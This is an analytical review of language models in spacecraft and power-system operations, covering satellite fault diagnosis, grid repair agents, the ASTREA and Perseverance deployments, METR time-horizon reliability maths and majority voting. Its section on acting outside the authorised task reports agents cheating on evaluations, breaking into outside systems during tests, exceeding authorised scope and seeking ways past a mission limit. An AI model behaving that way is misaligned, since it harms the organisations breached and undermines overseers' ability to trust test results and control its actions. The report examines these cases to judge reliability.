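*Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SpaceHMchat, a system that gives language models a more limited job: helping ground staff look after a satellite's solar panels, batteries and power circuits. The researchers tested it on laboratory hardware that reproduces a satellite power system, in which they could introduce 17 types of fault.

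The model first identifies what the power system is doing, then runs a conventional program to detect anomalies, names the fault, and searches documents for a remedy.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the operating condition | 50 of 50 correct |
| Run the anomaly detector | 49 of 50 succeeded at the first attempt, the last on a retry |
| Name the fault | 89.4% correct on more than 85,000 samples |
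| Find a remedy | 50 of 50 answers judged helpful, 939 of 965 citations traceable |

The perfect result in the first step is little evidence of the model's judgement, because the model followed a decision tree that people had already written, with steps such as "is the solar panel voltage above 1 volt?". Ordinary code could do the same in milliseconds, while the model took three seconds. The benefit of using the model is that a junior operator can ask a question in plain language and see the reasoning.

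Identifying the fault is the harder test. At 89.4% accuracy, about one diagnosis in ten is wrong, and in those cases the search for a remedy would start from the wrong fault. The main results also do not include a conventional classifier's score on the same data, so it is unclear whether a language model is the right tool for this step.

Di and colleagues say SpaceHMchat is suitable only as a copilot or as an agent for part of the task. They rule out a fully autonomous agent because space operations demand high reliability, people cannot transfer their responsibility to software, and people must keep complete control. The last two reasons would still apply if accuracy rose to 99.9%. But the copilot role protects the satellite only if the operator can recognise a wrong diagnosis, and they want junior staff to handle routine cases so that experts can work elsewhere. Their experiments evaluate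 the system's answers but don't measure how often a junior operator would catch a wrong one.

### Power grids and robots

Power grids allow a similar test, because engineers can calculate the effect of a switching command before anyone sends it. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) asked language models to repair simulated grids with overloaded lines, unsafe voltages or areas cut off from supply. The model could open and close switches, add batteries and reduce customers' demand. A standard power-flow program then calculated the effect of each plan on a copy of the grid. If the plan didn't improve the grid's condition, the software restored the previous state and the model tried again.

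GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash cleared every violation in every scenario. The smallest models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-nano, had success rates of 63% and 44%. GPT-4.1-nano rarely reduced demand, which may explain why it failed in scenarios where no other action would work. Gemini 2.5 Flash took less than 6 seconds on average, and the two largest models took more than 16 seconds.

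The planner could make mistakes on a copy of the grid and start again, so these success rates do not measure how often a model's first command would be safe. Zhang and colleagues had not yet compared the plans with those of conventional optimizers. One permitted action, installing a battery, is unrealistic in an emergency because no operator can do it in 16 seconds. The largest test network had 69 connection points, whereas a national grid has thousands.

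A single success rate also gives a plan that removes 17 of 18 violations the same score as one that removes none. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) avoids this problem in evaluating its GridDebugAgent, which disconnects a line, finds excessive voltage at two points, lowers the generators' voltage settings and reruns the simulation to confirm the repair. The evaluation separately counts the runs that remove all violations, those that only reduce them, and those in which the simulation reaches a solution at all. The last count matters because a power-flow calculation with no solution may mean that the grid would collapse.

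Physical trials are rarer than simulated ones, and their results have been worse. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models make the high-level decisions for a robot. The best models of October 2025 scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning several movements through space and understanding social situations. Models with extra training for work with robots did no better. The difficulty with planning matters for spacecraft, because an agent inspecting another spacecraft would have to plan movements in space. Vision models tested in Kerbal Space Program also had trouble judging motion.

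### What carries over to a spacecraft

The method of these tests carries over well to satellite operations. Orbits follow known laws, so a program can predict accurately whether a satellite will have its target in view tomorrow, much as a power-flow program can predict the load on a power line. A two-hour planning run also fits within a ground team's working day and within the gap of nearly three hours between typical contacts with a satellite in low orbit.

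The measured failure rates do not apply to real missions, because Wang and colleagues sampled only one range of difficulty and no mission would encounter their seven families in equal proportions. Failures also differ in their consequences. An empty imaging schedule wastes a day of a satellite's time but does not damage it, while a wrong diagnosis of a battery fault could lead an operator to disconnect the last good battery. A fair estimate of risk would have to weight each failure by its likely damage, and none of these studies does this.

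*AstroAgentBench* ends when the agent submits its plan, so it doesn't test how the agent would respond if a reaction wheel failed or cloud covered the target during the mission. The onboard planner on Earth Observing One had to revise its schedule when new observations came in, which took a different skill from finding a good schedule once.

Because the agents correct their physics against the verifier, they may also produce plans with almost no safety margin. For example, an agent may keep adjusting a plan until the verifier accepts a camera angle of 29.99 degrees where the limit is 30. That plan passes the benchmark, which uses the same verifier for final scoring, but a real satellite that points slightly less accurately than its model would exceed the limit. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the agent a stricter limit than the spacecraft's own and by checking the finished plan with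 a second simulator that the agent has never used.

Wang and colleagues advise against relying directly on current agents in operations. They would require expert review, certified planning software, independent verification and human authority over the final decision. These safeguards are practical for a weekly observing schedule, because a person can review the plan before the next contact. They are much harder to apply to a fault that starts while the satellite is out of contact, when an onboard language model would be most useful.

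## Language models on real missions

A few real missions have used language models since 2025. On the International Space Station, a small model adjusted one setting of a temperature controller. On Mars, a rover drove two routes that a large model on Earth had drafted. Most other flights used a language model only to answer questions or describe images. The table compares the main missions by what the model could decide and the safeguards between its answer and the hardware.

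| Deployment | What the model decided | What limited its effect | Likely cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTREA, space station, September 2025 | One setting of a learned temperature controller | A fixed range for the setting, and the controller itself | An overheated or underused computer |
| Perseverance, Mars, December 2025 | Waypoints for two drives | Engineers' review, a simulation, the rover's hazard avoidance | A stuck rover, if all three missed the error |
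| GuoXing satellites, early 2026 | Instructions for a robot on Earth | An agent program on the ground | A wrong movement by the robot |
| NAVI-Orbital, YAM-9 satellite, April 2026 | Labels and descriptions of images | It had no control of the satellite | A missed or mislabelled image |

### A temperature controller on the space station

*ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes an experiment on a computer mounted outside Columbus, the European laboratory of the International Space Station. The computer has 16 processor cores and no fan, so it heats up as it works. A test program kept 15 of the cores busy. A reinforcement-learning controller slowed cores down or switched them off to get as much computing done as possible while keeping every sensor reading at or below 57 °C. The sixteenth core ran both the controller and the language model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.54 billion parameters.

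The model controlled the cores only indirectly, by adjusting a number called α, which determines how readily the controller tries actions other than the one it currently rates best. A high α helps the controller find better strategies but also leads to more risky choices near the temperature limit.

The controller worked in episodes that each ended when a sensor passed the limit. After each episode, a program recorded how long the episode lasted, how much of that time the computer spent within one degree of the limit, and how fast the computer heated up. At the end of a fixed time window, the program put the averages into a prompt. The model then had to call a tool that set α in a high, middle or low range, left it alone, or reset it to 0.2. The tools kept α between 0.05 and 0.8, and the controller kept using the old value until an answer arrived.

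The prompt also contained rules for choosing α, such as using a low value for long episodes. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these rules almost instantly. Mousist compared ASTREA with the controller's standard automatic adjustment of α, but not with a program that followed the same rules, so the experiment can't show how much the model contributed beyond the rules.

The table shows averages and standard deviations. A thermal violation means that a sensor passed the limit.

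| Test | Thermal violations in 24 hours | Average episode (steps) | Processor use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, no language model | 89 ± 21 | 135 ± 33 | 16% |
| Laboratory, 60-minute window | 51 ± 4 | 142 ± 8 | 16% |
| Space station, no language model | 66 ± 24 | 450 ± 296 | 40% |
| Space station, 15-minute window | 82 ± 33 | 364 ± 190 | 23% |
| Space station, 90-minute window | 22 ± 9 | 1,555 ± 824 | 48% |

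With the 15-minute window, the computer overheated more often while doing less work. Mousist attributes this partly to the model's slow replies, which took from about 40 seconds to over 8 minutes. Slow replies had done little harm in the laboratory, where the temperature changed gradually. The station circles the Earth every 90 minutes, spending about half of each orbit in sunlight and half in shadow.

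Suppose a reply takes 8 minutes. The data from a 15-minute window are on average 7.5 minutes old when the window closes, 15.5 minutes old when the reply arrives, and 23 minutes old halfway through the period in which the new α applies. If heating rises and falls smoothly over each orbit, a reading from 23 minutes ago, a quarter of an orbit, does not show whether the computer is now warmer or cooler than average. The model could therefore recommend more exploration because of readings from a cool stretch, and the controller would take the added risks in full sunlight.

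A 90-minute window covers a whole orbit, and the next orbit is usually much like the last. The averages still apply when the reply comes 8 minutes late, because α no longer has to suit sunlight or shadow in particular. But if the cooling failed just after a window opened, the model might not respond for more than an hour and a half, so the longer window makes it suitable for slow tuning but useless for emergencies.

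The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The published averages and spreads are consistent with three runs of each kind. If there were three, two equally good systems would differ by at least as much as 66 and 82 about half the time, so the apparent harm from the short window may be due to chance. The drop from 66 to 22 is stronger evidence, though equally good systems would still show a gap that large in roughly 8% of such comparisons. Episode length adds little independent evidence because each violation ends an episode.

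The baseline figures in both comparisons also match to the second decimal place, so Mousist probably tested the controller without the language model once and compared both versions of ASTREA with those results. This saves time in orbit, but the angle between the station's orbit and the Sun shifts over weeks, which changes how long the station spends in shadow. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the dates of the runs. Alternating runs of the baseline and ASTREA would have removed this doubt.

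### Two drives on Mars

Human planners normally guide the Perseverance rover by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, engineers at JPL had Anthropic's AI model Claude choose them instead. Mars was about 20 light-minutes away, so nobody on Earth could have stopped the rover in time if a route had led it into danger.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the engineers ran Claude as an agent in Claude Code, a programming tool, and gave it data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude studied overhead pictures of the area, built a path from ten-metre segments, and criticised and revised its own waypoints. It then wrote the drive commands in Rover Markup Language, the format the rover's planners use.

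Claude identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples from pictures and data on the steepness of the ground, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The pictures came from HiRISE, a camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars.

Engineers reviewed the routes and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. At one point the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly, and the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely. Sand can end a mission; an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

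Claude was unlikely to catch this problem when it reviewed its own work, because it could only look at the same images again. The engineers improved the route because they had other evidence. JPL states that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, and that the team created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic's account of the ripples contradicts the first claim and weakens the second.

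The engineers also ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its position and any hazards along its route. On Mars, the AutoNav software provided a further safeguard by using the rover's own view to steer around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several possible paths as it moves.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. A map published by NASA marks seven waypoints on the second route, and the rover's track follows the planned line closely. This is good evidence that the rover could carry out the plan as the engineers sent it, but weaker evidence about Claude's first draft, because the rover did not drive that version.

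Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how many drafts the engineers rejected, how often AutoNav had to leave the planned line, or how the routes compare with ones that human planners drew for the same ground. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude will halve planning time. That would be a real gain even with every safeguard in place, but the forecast depends on review continuing to take less time than planning a route from scratch.

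The method does not seem to have become routine. In August 2026, *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported that AutoNav handled most of the rover's driving and that NASA was still testing AI for preparing routes. More specialised software makes the decisions on Mars itself. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes a separate program, the On Board Planner, which reschedules the rover's activities on the spot to save time and energy. Perseverance could not run a model like Claude on board because its main computer has only 256 megabytes of memory.

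### Labelling images in orbit

Researchers at JPL and the company Loft Orbital developed NAVI-Orbital to reduce the number of pictures that a satellite must send to the ground. It runs on YAM-9, a satellite in low Earth orbit. The system uses Gemma 3, a small vision-language model from Google, to classify and describe each picture and answer operators' questions about it, but not to steer the satellite. One agent analyses the pictures, another handles the questions, and a third coordinates the work.

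*NAVI-Orbital* (2026) describes a run on 16 April 2026 that was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first time a vision-language model worked entirely on board a spacecraft. On the ground, the system had correctly classified 88.2% of 7,960 aerial images into categories such as beach, mountain and residential area. In orbit, it processed uncorrected images from a camera it had not been trained on. The satellite had made only two live captures by the time ScienceAlert covered the work.

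With so many images, chance has little effect on the 88.2% accuracy, but two captures are too few to show whether it applies to the satellite's own pictures. An accuracy of 88.2% also means that about 940 images were labelled wrongly. Such errors would matter more if the satellite were looking for something rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a wildfire, and a detector is right 88% of the time, both for images with a wildfire and for those without. In 10,000 images, it would find about 9 of the 10 fires and raise about 1,200 false alarms.

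The missed fire may be the worse problem. Loft Orbital wants future satellites to report only when they detect something an operator has asked for. Nobody on the ground would then look at the other images, so operators would have no sign that the model had missed a fire. Even a model that only labels images can thus determine which data are kept.

The developers also promote how easily operators can give the satellite a new target. This used to involve writing commands, rechecking the onboard software and uploading new programs. With NAVI-Orbital, an operator edits a prompt. However, this skips the software check, which was also a safeguard, and the accuracy measured with one prompt may not hold for the next. A poor prompt here means losing some pictures, but skipping the check in a system that planned manoeuvres could lead to the loss of the satellite.

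The researchers did not test prompts designed to mislead the model, and they reasonably ask readers to treat their findings as "a feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization".

### Other models in orbit

Several other language models have run in space with less authority than ASTREA. Mousist mentions Space Llama, a version of Llama 3.2 on the International Space Station that helps astronauts find technical information and was not built to control anything. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions two more: an assistant that reached China's space station in July 2025, and a satellite that ran Google's Gemma on an Nvidia H100, a processor normally found in data centres. The satellite is probably Starcloud-1, which carries an H100 according to *Resuming Vision-Language Inference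 across Onboard Interruptions* (2026).

A Chinese trial in early 2026 went further, although it controlled hardware on Earth. An operator spoke a command, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, sent it to satellites belonging to the company GuoXing Aerospace. Language models on the satellites decided what to do and sent the answer back to OpenClaw, which moved a humanoid robot accordingly. Xinhua's *China's tech trial links space computing with OpenClaw, humanoid robot* calls the trial a success without giving the number of commands, the failures or the reply times. The report therefore shows that the whole chain can work, but not how reliably.

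On 27 July 2026, radio amateurs in Norway told a European satellite, OPS-SAT PRETTY, to run the video game Doom. Myle explains in *Someone Told a Satellite to Play Doom. It Obeyed* that a speech-to-text model transcribed the noisy signal and a program compared the result with a set phrase. This system was much narrower than a language-model agent, because it could start the game but could not act on an unexpected request. Myle notes that real use would require protection against false and replayed commands. An agent that acted on free-form speech would need this protection even more, because an attacker could ask it for anything.

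Other kinds of neural network have controlled spacecraft more directly. Reinforcement-learning controllers have turned satellites, and *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a vision model that was trained on board a small satellite and then pointed it at the Moon.

### Fitting a model on board

Engineers usually have to compress a language model before it can run on a spacecraft. For ASTREA, they stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Such compression slightly changes a model's answers, so the model in orbit differs slightly from the one tested on the ground.

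Deng and colleagues propose measuring the change directly. A standard quantity called the KL divergence measures how far the compressed model's probabilities for the next token depart from the original's, and is zero when they agree. If its average over a text is K, then

average difference between the two models' choices ≤ √(K/2)

The left side is the chance, averaged over the text, that the two versions pick different tokens when their random draws are matched as closely as possible. An average divergence of 0.02 would allow them to differ on up to 10% of tokens. Many differences would be harmless changes of wording, but one might turn "open" into "close". The limit applies only to the text used for the measurement, and a model writing its own answer can drift further.

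Deng and colleagues therefore treat compression that raises a model's test score but moves its answers further from the original model's as an untested change in behaviour. That is the right approach for flight software, though they have not yet tried their method on space tasks or flight hardware. They also point out that the European handbook on machine learning for spacecraft does not yet cover large language models, so each mission has to set its own standard.

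Better processors reduce the delay but do not remove it. In *Fast Instinct, Slow Reason* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters took 15.6 to 18.4 seconds per turn on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer with a graphics processor. This is far faster than ASTREA's slowest replies, but the task was to track moving objects in satellite video, where an observation lasts only tens of seconds. A small conventional program therefore selects the tracking settings after 2.5 seconds, while the language model interprets the operator's instructions.

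The researchers also let the language model decide when to call that program. Models with 2 to 27 billion parameters called it in at most three of nine video sequences, and the larger ones were no more reliable. These were ground tests on recorded video, but they suggest that some steps should run automatically however fast or capable the model becomes.

### What flights can measure

As of November 2026, no published flight appears to have given a language model sole, unchecked authority over a manoeuvre. Proposals for future missions also withhold such authority. Deng and colleagues leave control of motion with conventional controllers and pass the model's output through the same checks as any other plan. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026), which treats onboard language-model agents as a subject for future research, calls independent authorization of their actions essential.

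Flying a system is a good way to expose wrong assumptions. ASTREA reduced thermal violations by 42% over 24 hours in the laboratory, but its first setup in orbit seemed to increase them. Even if chance explains part of that increase, the flight led Mousist to consider the length of an orbit, which the laboratory had not reproduced.

Real missions provide little evidence of how often something fails. After two drives without a failure, the 95% upper limit on Perseverance's failure rate on routes planned with Claude is 78%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 drives without a failure, or some 20 months at one drive every two Martian days. The limit would apply to Claude, the engineers, the simulation and AutoNav together, rather than to Claude alone. All 300 drives could succeed even if the engineers had to correct a dangerous waypoint in one of every ten plans.

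Lin and colleagues list the shortage of tests in orbit among the main obstacles to using language models on satellites. Ground tests with real flight computers can partly make up for this shortage, and *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) tests an onboard agent this way. For Perseverance, JPL could test Claude at even lower cost by having it draft a route for every drive that human planners prepare, then running each unedited draft through simulation without sending it to Mars. JPL would learn much more about the model from how many drafts engineers would have had to correct, and how serious the errors were, than from another successful drive.

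## How consistently current agents complete long tasks

Most of the space experiments used old or small language models. The strongest models of late 2026 have almost no published results on spacecraft, so the best evidence of how consistently they work comes from other fields, mainly software engineering. Much of this evidence uses a measure called the time horizon.

### The time horizon

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish much sooner than a person would.

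METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. The test has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, which is high for short tasks and low for long ones. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

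In the 2025 paper, the best models had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its horizon at 80% success was about 3 hours, although Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and the strongest models fail too few. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of statistical method also matters more when models fail fewer tasks. METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50%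 horizons by up to 20%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's next set of measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that relies partly on another outlet, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so the one-week figure is less certain than the earlier ones.

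A long time horizon on software tasks does not guarantee good results on other tasks. Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon on software tasks, produced valid plans in only 26 of 35 attempts at the satellite-planning problems. The two results are not directly comparable because nobody timed people on the satellite-planning problems.

### What higher reliability costs

No operator would give a spacecraft to an agent that fails half its tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph with a success threshold of only 50% does not address reliability at all. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

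The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a long task consists of many small steps, that a mistake in any of them ruins the task, and that the agent is equally likely to make one in every minute of the task. The chance of success then halves at regular intervals, as a radioactive substance does. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of T,

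chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

Engineers call the failure rate per unit of time the hazard, so this is a constant-hazard model. If T is 16 hours, the agent has about a 4% chance of failing in each hour of the task. Solving for t gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

t = T × log₂(1/p)

For 80% success, the task length is 16 hours × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5 hours. It falls to 14 minutes for 99% success and 83 seconds for 99.9%. At success rates this high, reducing the failure rate to a tenth requires tasks about one-tenth as long.

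The measured 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is 3 or 4 hours, which is lower than the 5 hours that the constant-hazard model predicts. The shortfall was proportionally much larger for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, while the constant-hazard model predicts 93 minutes at 80%.

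One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent also always fails a few short tasks, those failures lower its success rate at lengths where the constant-hazard model predicts almost perfect results. An agent that always fails 2% of one-minute tasks cannot reach 99% success at that length, even if it always completes the others.

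METR's curve allows for this, because its steepness can vary from model to model:

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (T/t)^β

With horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%, β is about 0.83. The table extends both formulas to higher success rates.

| Required success | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
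| 80% | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 14 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and small changes in the data can change them greatly. With Naam's figure of 4 hours at 80%, the type of curve METR uses gives 10 minutes at 99% instead of 4 minutes.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed similar trends. If they do and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a 99% horizon of 4 minutes would reach an hour in a little over a year. But individual models can depart from the trend. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

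These figures illustrate the two formulas and do not forecast how an agent would perform on a spacecraft. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in those fields also grew exponentially, but from different levels, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

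Running a satellite is often a series of short tasks. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a 30-day month with eight contacts a day is 240 short tasks. If the agent has a 0.99 probability of handling each contact correctly, and the contacts are independent, the chance of a month without a failure is 9%. If the probability is 0.999, the chance rises to 79%.

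### Success on every attempt

An average success rate does not show how an agent's failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results were mixed. It would then average 50% over all three groups and have about a 34% chance of completing a randomly chosen task six times out of six. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average, but it would complete a task six times out of six less than 2% of the time.

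Researchers measure this with the share of tasks that an agent completes on all k attempts, often written pass^k. If the agent succeeds at task i with probability pᵢ, and the attempts are independent,

pass^k = the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in k attempts. In the GPT-5 example, pass@6 is 66%, nearly twice pass^6. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones may care most about pass@k. Pass^k is more relevant to an engine burn, which a spacecraft may get only one chance to make.

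IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. The test requires models to find and combine figures from real spreadsheets and reports. The result is OpenAI's own, and it is consistent with a wide range of average accuracies. If Astra got 62.5% of the questions right every time and the rest wrong every time, its average would be 62.5%. If it had the same chance of answering every question correctly on each attempt, its average would be about 91%, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625.

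If an agent fails every time on certain tasks, a rehearsal will reveal them, and the operator can keep those tasks away from the agent. If every task instead carries a 9% risk of failure, a single rehearsal will usually go well and the agent may still fail in flight. Repeated tests can distinguish these cases, but five or six attempts per task are too few to show that any one task is safe. After six successes in six attempts, the failure rate on that task could still be as high as 39%.

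Repeating the same task measures only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, proposes twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changes in wording or conditions. Predictability is how well anyone can tell in advance when the agent will fail, and safety concerns how much harm its failures cause.

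The Princeton team tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had risen but reliability had improved only slightly. An operator therefore cannot assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable. The tests predate the models of autumn 2026, and neither benchmark involved controlling a physical system, so the size of the gap between gains in accuracy and reliability is unknown for spacecraft control.

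### Tests and real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Agents do worse on work that lacks these features. Naam compared horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. On the employees' work, agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The estimates from METR's chart were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

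Part of the gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of three or four times. Employees also choose which tasks to give agents, and these may be harder or easier than METR's. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that an operator should not plan around horizons measured on tidy tasks.

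Human judges have reached similar conclusions about the newest models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests for its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close and models a year earlier had been far off.

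Two other differences matter more for spacecraft. Few of METR's tasks require an agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize mistakes. Both are on METR's own list of the ways its tasks are unrealistic, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent that breaks a program can usually read the error message and fix the program, and METR then counts the task as a success. But an agent cannot recover propellant it has vented from a spacecraft, so it would fail more often there even if it made mistakes at the same rate in both jobs.

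METR's measure compares successive models on the same tasks and shows large gains, so Witkin goes too far in doubting that it reveals anything of substance. His criticism is stronger against using a 50% horizon as evidence that an agent can be left in command.

### Acting outside the authorised task

All these measures become hard to interpret when an agent scores well by breaking the rules. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs that involved cheating. METR adds that the agent program's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats.

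In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had misconfigured. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These cases are good evidence that capable agents sometimes go beyond their assigned task, but they do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

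A PD controller cannot fail in this way, because it can only output a torque. No input can make it open a file or contact another computer.

A reinforcement-learning controller that exploits its reward is a closer parallel. One example is the simulated lander that hovers instead of landing. But the lander can only fire its thrusters, so engineers know every command it could issue. It also learns to hover during training, so engineers can usually find the problem in simulation before launch.

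A language-model agent can combine general-purpose tools in ways its designers did not list. It may first go beyond its task during a mission, and engineers may not be able to reproduce this by replaying the same inputs. Tests for spacecraft work should therefore count a run as a failure if the agent exceeds its authority, even if it returns the right data.

More capable models will not necessarily have this problem less often, because skill at getting around obstacles also helps an agent get around limits. Some of Maranto's GPT-4 agents looked for a way past the altitude limit that ruled out their landing mission, and a more capable model might have found one.

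## Voting among several models

An operator who does not want to rely on a single model can put the same question to several and act on the majority answer. Engineers have long used voting to protect computers against hardware faults. In the usual arrangement, triple modular redundancy, three units perform the same computation and a component called the voter outputs the result that at least two of them produce. Voting works well if the units rarely fail on the same task. Language models from different companies share many of their mistakes, so voting among them helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

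### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose each of three models fails on a task with probability p, and the failures are independent. Exactly two models fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The vote fails in either case, so

probability that the vote fails = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 5%, the vote fails about 0.7% of the time, a seventh as often as one model. If p is 50%, voting makes no difference, and above 50% the vote fails more often than one model.

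Now suppose that half of each model's failures have a cause that affects all three models, such as an ambiguous sentence in the spacecraft's manual. This common-cause failure defeats the vote in 2.5% of tasks. In the other 97.5%, each model fails independently with probability 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or about 2.6%, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.19% for the vote. The total is

0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0019 ≈ 2.7%

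The voter can fail too, for example by treating two spellings of the same command as different answers. If it fails on 1% of tasks, the total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.027 ≈ 3.7%

Adding more models would barely help, because even with a hundred, the shared cause and the voter would still produce a failure rate of about 3.5%.

The formula also assumes that the models are equally good. If the best one fails on 1% of tasks and the other two on 10% each, the vote fails on about 1.2%, even if the failures are independent. The operator would do slightly better using the best model alone.

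### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two units with identical hardware and software to measure its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside as a backup. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both shut down about 37 seconds into the flight on 4 June 1996, the backup just before the active unit.

Both units were running a routine left over from Ariane 4 that served no purpose after lift-off. It tried to store a number related to horizontal speed as a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so the number did not fit. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error, because the designers were thinking of hardware failures and expected the backup to take over. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the flight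 computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

The Board noted that the error had switched off two healthy units. A third copy of the software would have stopped for the same reason. The designers had protected four of the seven risky number conversions but not the one that failed, because they believed the value could never grow too large. Testing the units with Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the mistake, but nobody had done so. One remedy in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to have such sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping.

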